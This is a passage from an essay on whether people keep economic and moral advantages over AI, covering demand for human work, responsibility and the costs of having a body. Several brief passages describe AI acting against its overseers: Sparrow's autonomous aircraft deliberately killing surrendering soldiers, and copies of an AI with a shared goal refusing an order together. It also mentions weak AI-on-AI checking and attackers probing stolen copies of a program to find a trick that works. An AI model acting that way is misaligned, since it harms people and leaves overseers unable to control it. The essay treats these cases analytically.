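If people value knowing that a human was involved, sellers have a reason to lie about it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant was right 60 percent of the time, when guessing would have scored about 50 percent. People also tended to assume that the pictures they liked were made by humans. They judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while other participants judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6 percent of the time. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent picked an AI-made favourite.

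Columbia Business School reports a pretest in which people generally couldn't tell human art from AI imitations, even when they felt strongly that they could. A dishonest seller could therefore charge the premium for human work on something a machine made. Once buyers realised this, they might stop paying the premium to anyone.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for systems that certify work as human-made. It cites Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI-generated submissions, as an early sign that the market is dividing, but acknowledges that this isn't yet evidence of a lasting price premium.

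Even buyers who care only that a human made their pot or is listening to them may insist on meeting in person as proof, by watching the potter at work or seeing the therapist in an office. A seller can easily fake a signature on a pot, and software can write messages in a therapist's name. Faking a person across a table would require a robot that nobody could distinguish from a human. Today's robots are far from that and still struggle with keys and rubbish bags. In *At least you're likable*, a reply to Imas, Willemyns expects that work may become more physical again as human contact grows scarce.

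Buyers can inspect a body to check that a provider is human, which gives the body value even for services that don't strictly need one. But that value could disappear as robots improve. A robot that matched a human body in every function, including appearance, could pass the same inspection, and buyers would again have to rely on certificates and laws.

### Whether tastes will last

People may also stop valuing human presence. Those who grow up with patient, well-informed machines might see a human therapist as worse and less available. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* suggests that attitudes to AI empathy can improve with familiarity, and the buyers of computer games had no measurable preference for humans to begin with.

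Imas replied to Patel that natural selection should preserve the taste for human company or even strengthen it, because people who are content with simulated company are less likely to find partners and have children. Patel answered that this depends on how people reproduce in future, and Imas agreed that very long lives would also change the argument. Selection also takes many generations, while AI systems change within months. Even if Imas is right about the distant future, a therapist could lose every client long before selection restored demand for human therapists.

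A more modest defence is that buyers care more about human involvement for some of the three things they may want than for others. If people don't care who designed a one-minute game, that is weak evidence that they will stop caring who holds their hand in hospital.

### A small sector in a huge economy

Patel expects human services to become an ever smaller share of the economy, even though people will still pay baristas and performers. People will also buy machine-made goods, so some of their money will leave the human economy. Patel thinks little of it will come back, because machines building factories for other machines have no use for such services. Imas accepts that an independent AI would have no reason to prefer dealing with people.

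The economist Philip Trammell, who took part in the same conversation, makes a historical argument. A Mongolian several centuries ago, knowing only the goods of the time, might have predicted that much richer people would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell writes that the rich have probably always spent more than the poor on human services. Today's rich may therefore be a bad guide to how people will spend once everyone is that wealthy, because new machine-made products will exist by then.

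Imas replies that singers are too narrow a category. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But many of these workers have their jobs because machines can't yet do the work, not because customers insist on a human. Hotel guests may like a friendly receptionist without caring who washes the sheets. Imas concedes that nobody has the data to separate the two groups. He suggests asking customers, task by task, how much less they would pay for a service if a machine did that task.

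Trammell's history is a good reason to doubt that human services will dominate the economy, but he accepts that they might. If people quickly get their fill of machine-made goods, those goods could become so cheap that they make up a small part of total spending, however many are produced. Something like this has happened with computing. Patel notes that the number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. But he adds that advanced AI chips now cost more to rent than three years ago, because better models have made them more useful.

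A small share also needn't mean low pay. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people spent only 1 percent of it on human services, that spending would equal the whole economy's output today. Imas claims that the relational sector will remain large enough to employ many people, not that workers' share of total income will hold up. Similarly, people can keep doing the work Restrepo calls supplementary while the rest of the economy grows.

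### Too many sellers

Pay also depends on how many people compete for the work. Suppose customers spend $3 trillion a year on human services and 50 million people provide them, so they earn an average of $60,000 before costs. If 100 million people who have lost other jobs join them, spending would have to triple to keep average earnings the same. If spending only doubled, average earnings would fall to $40,000.

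Averages would also hide large differences between people. Willemyns expects the relational sector to split into many small fields, each with its own standard of excellence, which would give more people a chance to stand out. But she thinks most of the rewards within each field may still go to a few people. For example, everyone who wants fountain pen reviews can follow the best reviewer instead of the tenth best. She adds that social skills are roughly as heritable as intelligence, so an economy that rewarded charm might be no fairer than one that rewards exam results.

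Having to be physically present limits this concentration. A popular reviewer can reach everyone who owns a fountain pen, but the world's best nurse can care for only a few patients at a time, so the rest need somebody else. Jobs that must be done in person should therefore spread income more widely than jobs that reach customers through a screen.

Customers' time also limits how much of this work people can do. An hour of one-to-one care takes an hour of the patient's day, so if every adult gave such care for 40 hours a week, people would have to receive an average of about 40 hours a week each. In group services the total is higher, since a teacher with 20 pupils takes up 20 hours of pupils' time for every hour worked. Babies and very ill people can use care around the clock, but most adults would want some of the day to themselves.

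## Pain, death and responsibility

People may stop wanting human company, but they will still be able to suffer and die. One argument is that only a creature that can suffer really knows right from wrong, so machines could never rightfully take humanity's place. Another is that only such a creature can answer for a mistake, so machines will always need people to take responsibility for their work.

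### Stewart's argument

Stewart wanted a reason for avoiding human extinction that went beyond people's preference for staying alive. He looked for something valuable that humans have and machines never will. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A central nervous system ties a mind to the physical world and lets it feel pain, fear, joy and love.
2. Only a being with such feelings can fully understand what its actions do to others, and so have a lasting knowledge of right and wrong.
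3. Nobody can manufacture or simulate a central nervous system. It has to grow.
4. So AI systems, however capable, will never have a rightful claim to lead in humanity's place.

Stewart supports the first premise with the example of fear. The heart speeds up, the pupils widen and blood moves to the muscles, so fear is partly bodily. This is plausible, but it also applies to many other animals. A dog has a central nervous system too, and its heart races when it is frightened. If humans are fitter to lead than dogs, it must be for some other reason, such as language or the ability to reason about strangers. Stewart expects machines to be better than people at most things of that kind.

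The second premise rests on a comparison with psychopaths, who can imitate empathy to win someone's trust and then exploit them without regret. Stewart thinks an AI that has learned to sound kind would be much the same. But psychopaths have human nervous systems, produced by the same three billion years of evolution as everyone else's, so growing one doesn't guarantee good conduct. Stewart could answer that feeling is necessary for ethics but not sufficient. People would then still have to judge each possible leader by how they behave, as they do now.

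It is also unclear whether feeling is necessary. A machine that felt nothing wouldn't know what pain is like, but it could know that people hate pain, and it might predict better than any person what would cause it. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still learn that it is wrong to hit someone. But they do feel grief and fear, so their example doesn't show that something with no feelings at all could learn this.

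Stewart's argument about reliability is stronger. He warns that an AI could reverse its ethics in a single processing cycle, whereas human ethics are written into DNA. The claim about DNA fits badly with his account of how people left the law of the jungle behind and widened their ideas of rights over a few thousand years. Human DNA has hardly changed in that time, so people must have learned much of their ethics, and they can lose what they have learned. The worry about AI is reasonable, because someone can rewrite a program in seconds and can't do that to a person. But this is a difference in how easily a mind can change, and a machine with feelings might be just as easy to rewrite as one without them.

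To support the third premise, Stewart estimates that repeating the evolution behind human ethics would take a computer at least as large as the solar system and several hundred million years, but he gives no calculation. Engineers don't need to repeat evolution to copy its result, and an embryo turns into a baby in nine months. Stewart would reply that the baby is grown, which is his point. But if growing works, a machine could contain grown parts. Some experimental systems already connect living nerve cells to ordinary computer equipment.

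### Consciousness and life

Stewart holds that even a conscious AI would not matter morally as a living being does. Erasing one might be a great loss, he writes, but it wouldn't be immoral. His view depends on an unusual definition of consciousness, which requires that a system be aware of itself, make its own decisions and look back on them with satisfaction or regret. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses a more common definition: a being is conscious if it feels like something to be that being. A machine that was conscious in Seth's sense would have experiences, and if some of them were unpleasant, Stewart's reason for thinking it harmless to mistreat the machine would no longer hold.

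Seth doubts that today's kind of computer could be conscious in this sense. He defends *biological naturalism*, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Its main rival is *computational functionalism*, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out.

In a well-known thought experiment that favours the functionalists, a surgeon replaces someone's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts, each responding to every input exactly as the cell it replaced did. The person behaves normally throughout. Replacing one cell surely wouldn't end their consciousness, and it is hard to say which later replacement would, so the finished silicon brain should be conscious too.

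Seth replies that such parts may be impossible to make. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's chemical signals, drifts freely through cell membranes, so silicon cells would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some nerve cells fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, so their signalling also helps keep them alive. A computer program can move from one machine to another, but Seth sees no similarly clean division between what the brain does and what it is made of. He also cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the thought experiment assumes its conclusion, because if consciousness depends on living material, it would change as the surgeon removed that material.

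A functionalist can accept all the chemistry and still say that it keeps a brain running but doesn't make it conscious. One commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculator does add. Stewart quotes a thinker on the other side who says that a flight simulator doesn't fly. The dispute is largely about whether consciousness is more like rain and flight or more like addition. The writer of a reply in the same comment thread leans towards addition but admits to never having seen a really compelling argument for it.

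Seth's conclusion is more cautious than Stewart's. He says his arguments don't disprove functionalism, that life need not be based on carbon, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Kleiner adds in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers could perhaps build them into something that isn't alive.

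Living things survive by homeostasis, which means keeping temperature, energy and other conditions within safe limits. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose that an intelligent machine should likewise aim to preserve itself. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they want robots to sense danger to their own existence, and expect the robots to need something like feelings to guide them to safety.

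This goes further than the simulated energy levels that Kadambi and colleagues suggest, because a robot that could really break would have something to lose. But Man and Damasio write of an "artificial equivalent of feeling", and a robot might guard its battery without feeling anything. Their proposal would give machines needs, but whether it would also give them pain depends on which theory of consciousness is right. The third premise holds only if every project of this kind fails, however good the engineers become. There is much better evidence that today's computers feel nothing than that no machine ever could feel.

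### Rightful claims and actual power

Even if Stewart is right, a moral advantage brings no income or power by itself. The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu make this easy to see in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They score society's welfare at any moment as

U(C) + λ × V(X)

where C is what people consume and X is the resources taken up by AI agents that nobody has checked and that have drifted from what people wanted. U and V turn these amounts into welfare. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agents' consumption counts. At 0, those resources are wasted. At 1, the agents are humanity's successors and the resources are their inheritance. Stewart is in effect arguing for 0. Choosing 0 lowers the score of a world in which machines take everything, but it doesn't put any food or electricity back in people's hands.

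Stewart may not need such a strong conclusion. If an AI killed everyone, the victims would lose just as much whether or not the AI had feelings. Human extinction can be a catastrophe even if humans aren't the only beings that matter.

### Sparrow on punishment

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous military aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft does this deliberately, not through a malfunction, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have taken too many resources. Sparrow asks whom a court should try for the crime.

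The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience will do things its programmers couldn't predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may miss. But unlike a shell, the aircraft chooses its targets, and the more its decisions are its own, the less fair it is to punish the officer for them.

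That leaves the aircraft itself. An army could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks none of this would punish it unless it suffered. The suffering would have to be serious enough that people who had punished the wrong machine would feel they owed it something. Sparrow believes machines will never suffer in this way. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to bear full blame. Since he thinks a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

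If Sparrow is right, people have an advantage that no improvement in machines' skill can remove. It comes from being able to suffer rather than from being mortal, since a court could punish an immortal being that hated prison. People would lose this advantage if machines became able to suffer. Sparrow points out that armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die, but a robot that could suffer punishment would be a moral person, and its death would matter as much as a soldier's. Similarly, a landlord who bought such a robot as a technician would owe it much of what employers owe people.

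### Companies, insurance and bonds

Companies have no nervous systems, yet courts fine them and customers demand that they put things right. Sparrow's defenders can say that fines work because they hurt people, such as shareholders who lose money and managers who lose their jobs. That is true of nearly all companies today, but it would be less true of a company run by AI systems on behalf of a trust fund. Customers might still accept that company's guarantee if it had enough money to honour it.

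If one replacement valve in 200 fails, and each failure floods a room and does $40,000 of damage, the average loss is $200 per repair. An insurer who knows these figures can charge a little over $200 and compensate every victim. Or the AI's owner could post a bond, a sum that a third party holds and pays out if the repair fails. If AIs could own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, an AI could post its own bond, and it would have a reason to be careful as long as losing money set back its goals. After a failure, engineers could also correct the program and all its copies more reliably than prison reforms offenders.

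Victims can get compensation, and owners can discourage and prevent further mistakes, without making anyone suffer. Only retribution clearly needs a being that can suffer, and few people want retribution for a flooded storeroom. If the flood electrocuted someone, the family might take the insurer's money and still want a person to face them and explain. Sparrow writes about killing in war, where he thinks even an enemy deserves that much respect. His argument loses most of its force when applied to ordinary repairs.

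Insurance is limited because insurers need to know how often repairs fail. When an AI invents a new kind of repair, there is no record of failures, so somebody has to judge whether the work is sound.

### Why checking could become scarce

Catalini and colleagues think this kind of judgement will be one of the main things people sell. As AI makes it cheap to do almost anything, they expect the shortage to be of people who can tell whether the work is right and will stand behind it. They put the cost of having a person verify a task at

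w × t / S

where w is the expert's pay, t is how long a mistake would take to come to light, and S is the expert's experience. The delay counts in full because whoever approves the work carries the risk until the truth comes out. A joint that might corrode over five years is therefore expensive to approve, even if inspecting it takes ten minutes. Experience lowers the cost because someone who has seen many old joints can foresee how a new one will age.

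A machine takes over a task when it can do it for less than a person's wage. A person checks the result only if checking costs less than the owner is willing to spend. These two conditions give four kinds of work, shown here with invented examples.

| | Affordable for a person to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap for AI to do | *Safe industrial zone*: finding which valve leaks | *Runaway risk zone*: designing pipework to last 30 years |
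| Expensive for AI to do | *Human artisan zone*: changing the valve | *Pure tacit zone*: building up a good repair crew |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the runaway risk zone, where owners may use the AI's unchecked designs because they keep the savings while other people bear many of the losses. Owners may also get a second AI to check the first, but two systems trained on similar data tend to miss the same errors. Strict liability and compulsory insurance make owners pay for more of the damage, so they have more reason to spend on checking. On this account, insurance creates work for human experts. Much of the income may still go to whoever can cover large losses. Catalini and colleagues expect top experts to gather in a few big firms that can afford to guarantee results.

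They tie checking to "embodied experience" because they see human intelligence as a product of metabolism, physical danger and social life, while machines learn from what people have recorded. Many failures appear only when someone puts a plan into practice, and nobody records all of them. For example, a technician may distrust a joint because it feels the way the last one did before it gave way.

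But their equations have no term for a body. Experience grows with practice at any work that machines can measure, so a tax lawyer's experience counts in the same way as a plumber's. "Embodied" seems to mean mainly that the knowledge is in someone's head and hands and not yet in a database. A robot that had done 10,000 repairs would have this kind of experience too. Catalini and colleagues themselves suggest intuition may just be the brain's way of processing data that nobody has yet learned to compress.

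They call the advantage precarious partly because of a problem they name the *missing junior loop*. People become experts by doing routine work, which machines take over first. In the simplest version of the model, a person's experience settles at their yearly hours of practice divided by the share of experience they lose each year. A technician who does 1,000 hours of repairs a year and loses a tenth of their experience each year ends up with 10,000 hours of experience. If robots take four-fifths of the repairs, that eventually falls to 2,000, and at the same pay checking costs five times as much. Simulators could replace the lost practice, but a machine can also learn any task that can be simulated perfectly.

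The experts who remain face the *codifier's curse*. Each time they correct an AI, they produce an example that can train its successor. An expert who refuses gains little, because the AI's owner can pay someone else to make the corrections.

The equations support this story less firmly than the prose does. In an extension of the model, pay rises faster than experience. If an expert with twice the experience earns four times as much, each check costs twice as much. Losing experience would then make checking cheaper, the opposite of what the missing junior loop predicts. Both pressures are believable, but we can't tell from the model how strong they will be.

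### Who answers for a failed repair

Suppose the AI that runs a building chooses and orders a new valve. A technician wearing camera glasses fits it exactly as instructed and signs a form certifying the repair. The next morning the valve bursts because it was too weak for the pressure in the pipes, and it does $40,000 of damage. The AI had the pressure readings, but the technician didn't.

It would be fair to blame the technician if they had damaged the thread while fitting the valve. They would also be at least partly to blame if they had noticed the weak part, had the authority to stop and said nothing. In the case as described, theirs is the only signature on the form, but they followed the instructions correctly and had no way to discover the mistake.

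The signature is also nearly useless as a guarantee. A technician who signs for 20 repairs a week signs for about 1,000 a year. If one in 200 fails, the technician is responsible for about five failures and $200,000 of damage a year, which hardly any technician could pay. The owner therefore needs an insurer even with the signature, which only adds someone to blame.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) compares the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, to a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Taking the blame protects the system's reputation.

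One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and a pilot had raised the nose when he needed to lower it. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and said less about the sensors, which Airbus knew could ice up and was already replacing on other planes. The two younger pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, so they had little practice at flying when the automation disconnected.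 This was, in effect, an early case of Catalini and colleagues' missing junior loop.

Elish doesn't claim that operators are always blameless or always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The machine's display wrongly showed that it had given no dose, so operators could learn of the fault only from patients who reported pain. Investigators had also worked on the case for months before the public heard of it. People seem more likely to blame the nearest human when a failure is sudden and public. Soon after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault but its backup driver might face charges. The driver had been looking down, but the car's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency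 braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

Sparrow saw the same danger in holding officers responsible for weapons they can't control. Responsibility benefits a worker only if it comes with information, time and the right to refuse. Suppose the technician gets the pressure readings and an hour to check the AI's plan, at a cost of $60, and this cuts failures from one in 200 to one in 1,000. The average loss per repair falls from $200 to $40, a saving of $160 that makes the check worth paying for. Checking the plan is also a better job than following instructions through an earpiece.

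Paying a person to check an AI's repairs is worthwhile only while the AI makes enough mistakes. If one unchecked repair in 20,000 failed, at a cost of $40,000, the average loss would be $2 per repair, and no owner would pay $60 to reduce it. Checking would still be worthwhile where a failure could cost $40 million, as in a chemical plant, because the average loss would be $2,000. For ordinary repairs, the law might still require a human signature after checking had stopped being worthwhile. Owners would then look for the cheapest signature, and a site like RentAHuman could offer them hundreds of thousands of people who can't inspect a valve and need the money too much to refuse.

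## The body as a liability

People who sign for repairs they can't check usually do so because they need the money, largely to feed and house their bodies. Compared with software, a person is also slow to train, impossible to copy, easy to kill, and dependent on supplies that someone else may control.

### A person compared with a program

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over people. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) includes many of the same advantages and adds the cost of raising a child. The table draws on both.

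| | Person | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of one component | About 200 operations a second | About 2 billion operations a second |
| Top speed of signals | 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second |
| Ideas held in mind at once | Four or five | As many as the hardware allows |
| Effect of a long day's work | Tiredness | None |
| Effect of several decades | Permanent decline | None, if the owner replaces old hardware |
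| After a fatal accident | Skills are lost | The owner restores a saved copy |
| Time to produce another skilled worker | Two to three decades | The time it takes to copy a file |
| Cost of producing one | $216,000 to $252,000 to age 18 (US, 2010) | A computer to run the copy |
| Places it can work at once | One | As many as there are computers to run it |

The first row doesn't mean that machines think ten million times faster, because a brain has nearly 100 billion nerve cells working at the same time, while a large language model needs billions of calculations for every word. But Sotala points out that even a mind only 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

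Memory is harder to compare. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, less than a cheap smartphone. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, multiplies the number of connections in the brain by the information each could hold and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. That is at least 200 times the memory of the largest of 170 AI processors. The first estimate seems to measure how much people remember, and the second how much their brains could store.

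At present, copying probably matters more than speed. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours put in about 100 years of work between them. Copies help only with work that can be divided, however. Sotala gives the standard formula, known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

If workers can do 90 percent of a job side by side, 10,000 copies of a machine finish it just under ten times faster than one copy. Much physical work is harder to divide than that. For example, a worker has to drain a pipe before removing a valve, and the pipe drains no faster for a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than a technician.

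### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, explains why software can be copied and people can't. A trained digital network is a list of numbers, its connection strengths, and any suitable computer that loads them will behave the same way. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) calls such a network immortal because its knowledge can outlive the computer it runs on.

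*Mortal computation* is tied to one piece of hardware. Hinton describes analogue computers that would use very little power and learn to exploit the quirks of their own components. What one computer learned would not suit any other, and would be lost when that computer broke. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his earlier remark that the learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". Brains work like this too. A technician's feel for a corroded joint depends on connections in the technician's own brain, and nobody can copy them into an apprentice's.

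Digital copies can also pool what they learn. Each copy trains on different data and computes how its connection strengths should change. All the copies then adopt the average of these changes, so each benefits from data it didn't train on. A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only by training a younger one to imitate its answers, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful.

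In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a digital AI with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits. Olin-Ammentorp puts human speech, and many other activities, at around ten bits a second. At that rate, a person would need more than 3,000 years to pass on a trillion bits. This exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge, because many of the bits may be redundant, but a large gap would remain even if most of them were.

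The sharing Hinton describes mostly happens while developers train a model, and today's agents often learn little while they work. Mona, the agent in charge of the Stockholm café, kept forgetting what it had ordered. Olin-Ammentorp notes that people need no separate training phase and can use new information at once.

There may also be reasons to make machines mortal. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that hardware can save a great deal of energy by using its own physics to calculate, but small manufacturing differences then tie each network to its own chip. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that general intelligence may require this kind of hardware. If so, machines as capable as people might be as hard to copy as people. That is unlikely for abstract thought, since ordinary digital systems produced the mathematics of 2026. A robot with limited battery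 power might still use mortal hardware for movement.

### What a living body needs

A person needs air every few minutes and water every few days, and dies if their body temperature stays more than a few degrees from 37°C for long. A computer can sit switched off in a cold warehouse for a year and then start again. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog essay on the limits of human thought, describes brain cells as always close to failing because of slight changes in acidity, temperature, oxygen or nutrients. People also catch diseases, and a blow to the head can destroy what someone has learned over a lifetime.

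People need water and shelter, so anyone who can cut off the supply has power over them. A besieging army needn't storm a city that is running out of water. A company that owns all the housing in a mining town can threaten strikers with eviction. Threats of pain or death also work, often without being carried out. The owner of an AI system can cut its power, but a saved copy can be restarted years later. The delay would still matter to a machine with plans, because its rivals could act in the meantime.

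Bodies also make it harder for people to resist together. Each striker risks going hungry for a benefit that everyone will share, so each has a reason to let others take the risk. Copies of an AI with a single shared goal could all refuse an order at once. Sotala expects them to avoid the strikers' problem because losing a few copies wouldn't threaten the goal.

In an open conflict, a pathogen could kill people and leave machines running. Malicious software could disable machines without directly harming people, but people who used it could lose the hospitals and water systems that run on the same computers.

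People and machines also compete for land and energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use about 800 gigawatts, all of it from food. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) cites a forecast that the world's data centres will use an average of 64.5 gigawatts in 2026. Servers designed for AI account for 31 percent of that, or about 20 gigawatts, which is as much as the bodies of 200 million people use.

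Machines don't eat, so for now their competition with people for land and water is mostly local. OpenAI's data-centre complex in Abilene, Texas, covers 800 acres and will take 8 million gallons of the city's water to fill its cooling system, according to *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But crops typically turn less than 1 percent of the year's sunlight into food, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20 percent of the light they receive into electricity. Even with gaps between the panels, a field could supply machines with at least ten times as much energy as it could supply people through crops. Machines' owners might therefore be able to outbid farmers for the land.

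Machines might have a moral claim to the resources that human bodies need. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider mass-produced digital minds with far stronger claims to resources than people have. If the energy that feeds one person could support many digital minds that enjoyed their lives, an impartial judge might give it to the digital minds. This argument depends on machines being able to feel, which nobody has shown.

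### Life beside faster minds

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines in detail how people might live alongside emulated minds, or *ems*, which engineers create by scanning human brains closely enough to run them as software. An em starts with the memories, skills and temperament of a particular person, so its advantage over that person comes entirely from leaving the human body behind. This makes the scenario a good way to isolate the disadvantages of having a body.

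*Q&A with Robin Hanson*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a future in which having a body puts humans at a large disadvantage to ems, which are human minds emulated on computers. Ems typically run 1,000 times faster than people, so one lives through 11 months while a person sleeps for eight hours. Most are copies of the best few hundred humans, and they copy whole teams at once. Their economy doubles in less than a month. Competition between copies pushes wages below what humans can live on, so all humans have to retire.

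Hanson nevertheless expects humans to be rich as a group and to get richer quickly. Since they no longer work, their wealth has to come from what they own. Ems crowd into a few dense, hot cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". Ems have reason to live close together because they run so fast that signal delays seem long to them. A signal at the speed of light takes about 67 milliseconds to go halfway round the world, which would feel to an em like more than a minute.

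The argument is weak on how long "a while" would last. Ten years of human retirement would be 10,000 years to a typical em, and few human property arrangements have survived even 1,000. Sotala quotes an earlier article in which Hanson imagines billions of digital minds in the space of one skyscraper, paying "astronomical rents that would exclude most humans". Retired renters would have to keep moving away from the cities.

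Most ems have short lives even though they have no bodies. They are temporary copies that last a few hours, finish a task and then end or retire. Only the stored pattern and a few of the copies last longer.

According to Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* explains that the scenario needs cheap brain scanners and good models of brain cells. The AI systems of 2026 became powerful without either. The parts of the scenario that follow from speed and cheap copying still apply to them. But an em might spare retired humans because it remembers being human, and an AI trained from scratch would have no such memory.

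### Energy for each task

It is fairer to compare the energy a brain and an AI chip need for the same task than to compare their power use, because the chip may do far more in an hour. Defenders of the body often compare power use, pointing out that a brain runs on about 20 watts while a single AI chip uses hundreds. The table converts Bahi's energy estimates for AI tasks into the time a brain or a whole body could run on the same energy.

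| AI task | Energy (watt-hours) | Would run a brain for | Would run a body for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| One developer's daily use of coding agents | 2,150 | 4.5 days | 21.5 hours |

It is fairer to compare an agent's energy use with that of a person's whole body than with that of the brain alone, because the brain can't work without the body. On that basis, an agent uses less energy than a programmer who would need more than an hour and a half for the task. A person uses less on questions they can answer in a few seconds. The figures for agents are uncertain, since they come from two people's usage records. Bahi gives a range of 60 to 290 watt-hours for a single task, which excludes training, idle machines and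 chip manufacturing.

Some language models use about as much energy per word as a human brain, or less. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by a normal speaking rate of 200 words a minute and gets 6 joules a word. Twelve language models in a public benchmark used less. Bahi's figure for a short chat answer works out at roughly 5 to 10 joules a word, about the same as a brain and well below the 30 joules a whole body uses.

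Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks comparisons of human and machine energy use should leave out training on both sides, because "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life use about as much energy as training a fairly small model, with 10 billion parameters. Training the largest models takes billions of watt-hours. If one takes 22 billion, as much as raising 1,000 people to the age of 25, and its copies then do the work of 10,000 people, its training has used a tenth as much energy per worker as raising a person does. Altman also counts the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, but language models learned from what some of those people wrote, so that energy should be counted on both sides.

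Much of a model's efficiency comes from serving many users at once. A chip has to fetch the model's connection strengths from memory for every word, and answering dozens of requests together divides the energy this takes among them. A robot working alone in a crawl space with its own computer has no other requests to share that energy with. If the robot relies on a data centre instead, it stops working when the connection fails.

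The body does best at physical work. In an invented example, a repair robot draws 500 watts, its share of a data centre draws another 200, and it works at half human speed. It therefore uses 1,400 watt-hours to do what a human does in an hour. A human technician uses about 2,400 watt-hours a day, including during sleep, which comes to 300 for each hour of an eight-hour working day. The technician is nearly five times as energy-efficient as the robot.

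This is worth very little to an employer. At 16.8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the US household price that Bahi uses, the robot's 1,400 watt-hours cost 24 cents. The technician's energy for a whole day would cost 40 cents as electricity, but it comes from food, which costs many times more. Machines, unlike bodies, are also becoming more efficient. Google reports that the energy used by its median text request fell 33-fold in a year.

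### Repair and replacement

A better defence of the body is that it maintains itself. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, the physicist Frank Wilczek (2019) describes advantages on both sides. Machines are faster and don't die, and he expects them to lead space exploration because human bodies need water and supplies and can't withstand much radiation. But brains repair themselves and grow from cells that multiply, whereas chips are delicate and must be made in expensive clean rooms. Wilczek knew of nothing in engineering like that growth.

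A technician's cut hand heals without spare parts. A robot's broken hand has to be replaced, which may take an hour if the part is in stock and months if the factory has closed. However, a robot can be given a whole new arm, while people can't regrow a lost finger. People can also reproduce without a factory, but raising a child to adulthood takes about 20 years, while Davidson and Hadshar think an automated economy could double its number of robots in one year.

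The difference would matter most if industry collapsed. People lived without electricity for nearly all of their history, and some could do so again, although far fewer than eight billion. Hinton's immortal software could not run without working computers, even if backups survived, and for now, computers depend on people to make and maintain them.

Software also has weaknesses that people don't. Someone who steals a copy of a program can run it thousands of times, try a different threat or trick on each run, and use whatever works on the original. A person can't be copied and tested this way. Identical programs also share flaws, so an attack that defeats one may defeat them all, whereas people vary enough that few diseases kill everyone who catches them. Bostrom counts software's ease of editing as an advantage, but it also lets an attacker change a program's goals.

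### Which costs are specifically human

Some of the body's costs fall on anything physical, and a robot would share them.

| Cost to a person | Does a digital robot share it? |
|---|---|
| Takes up energy, materials and space | Yes |
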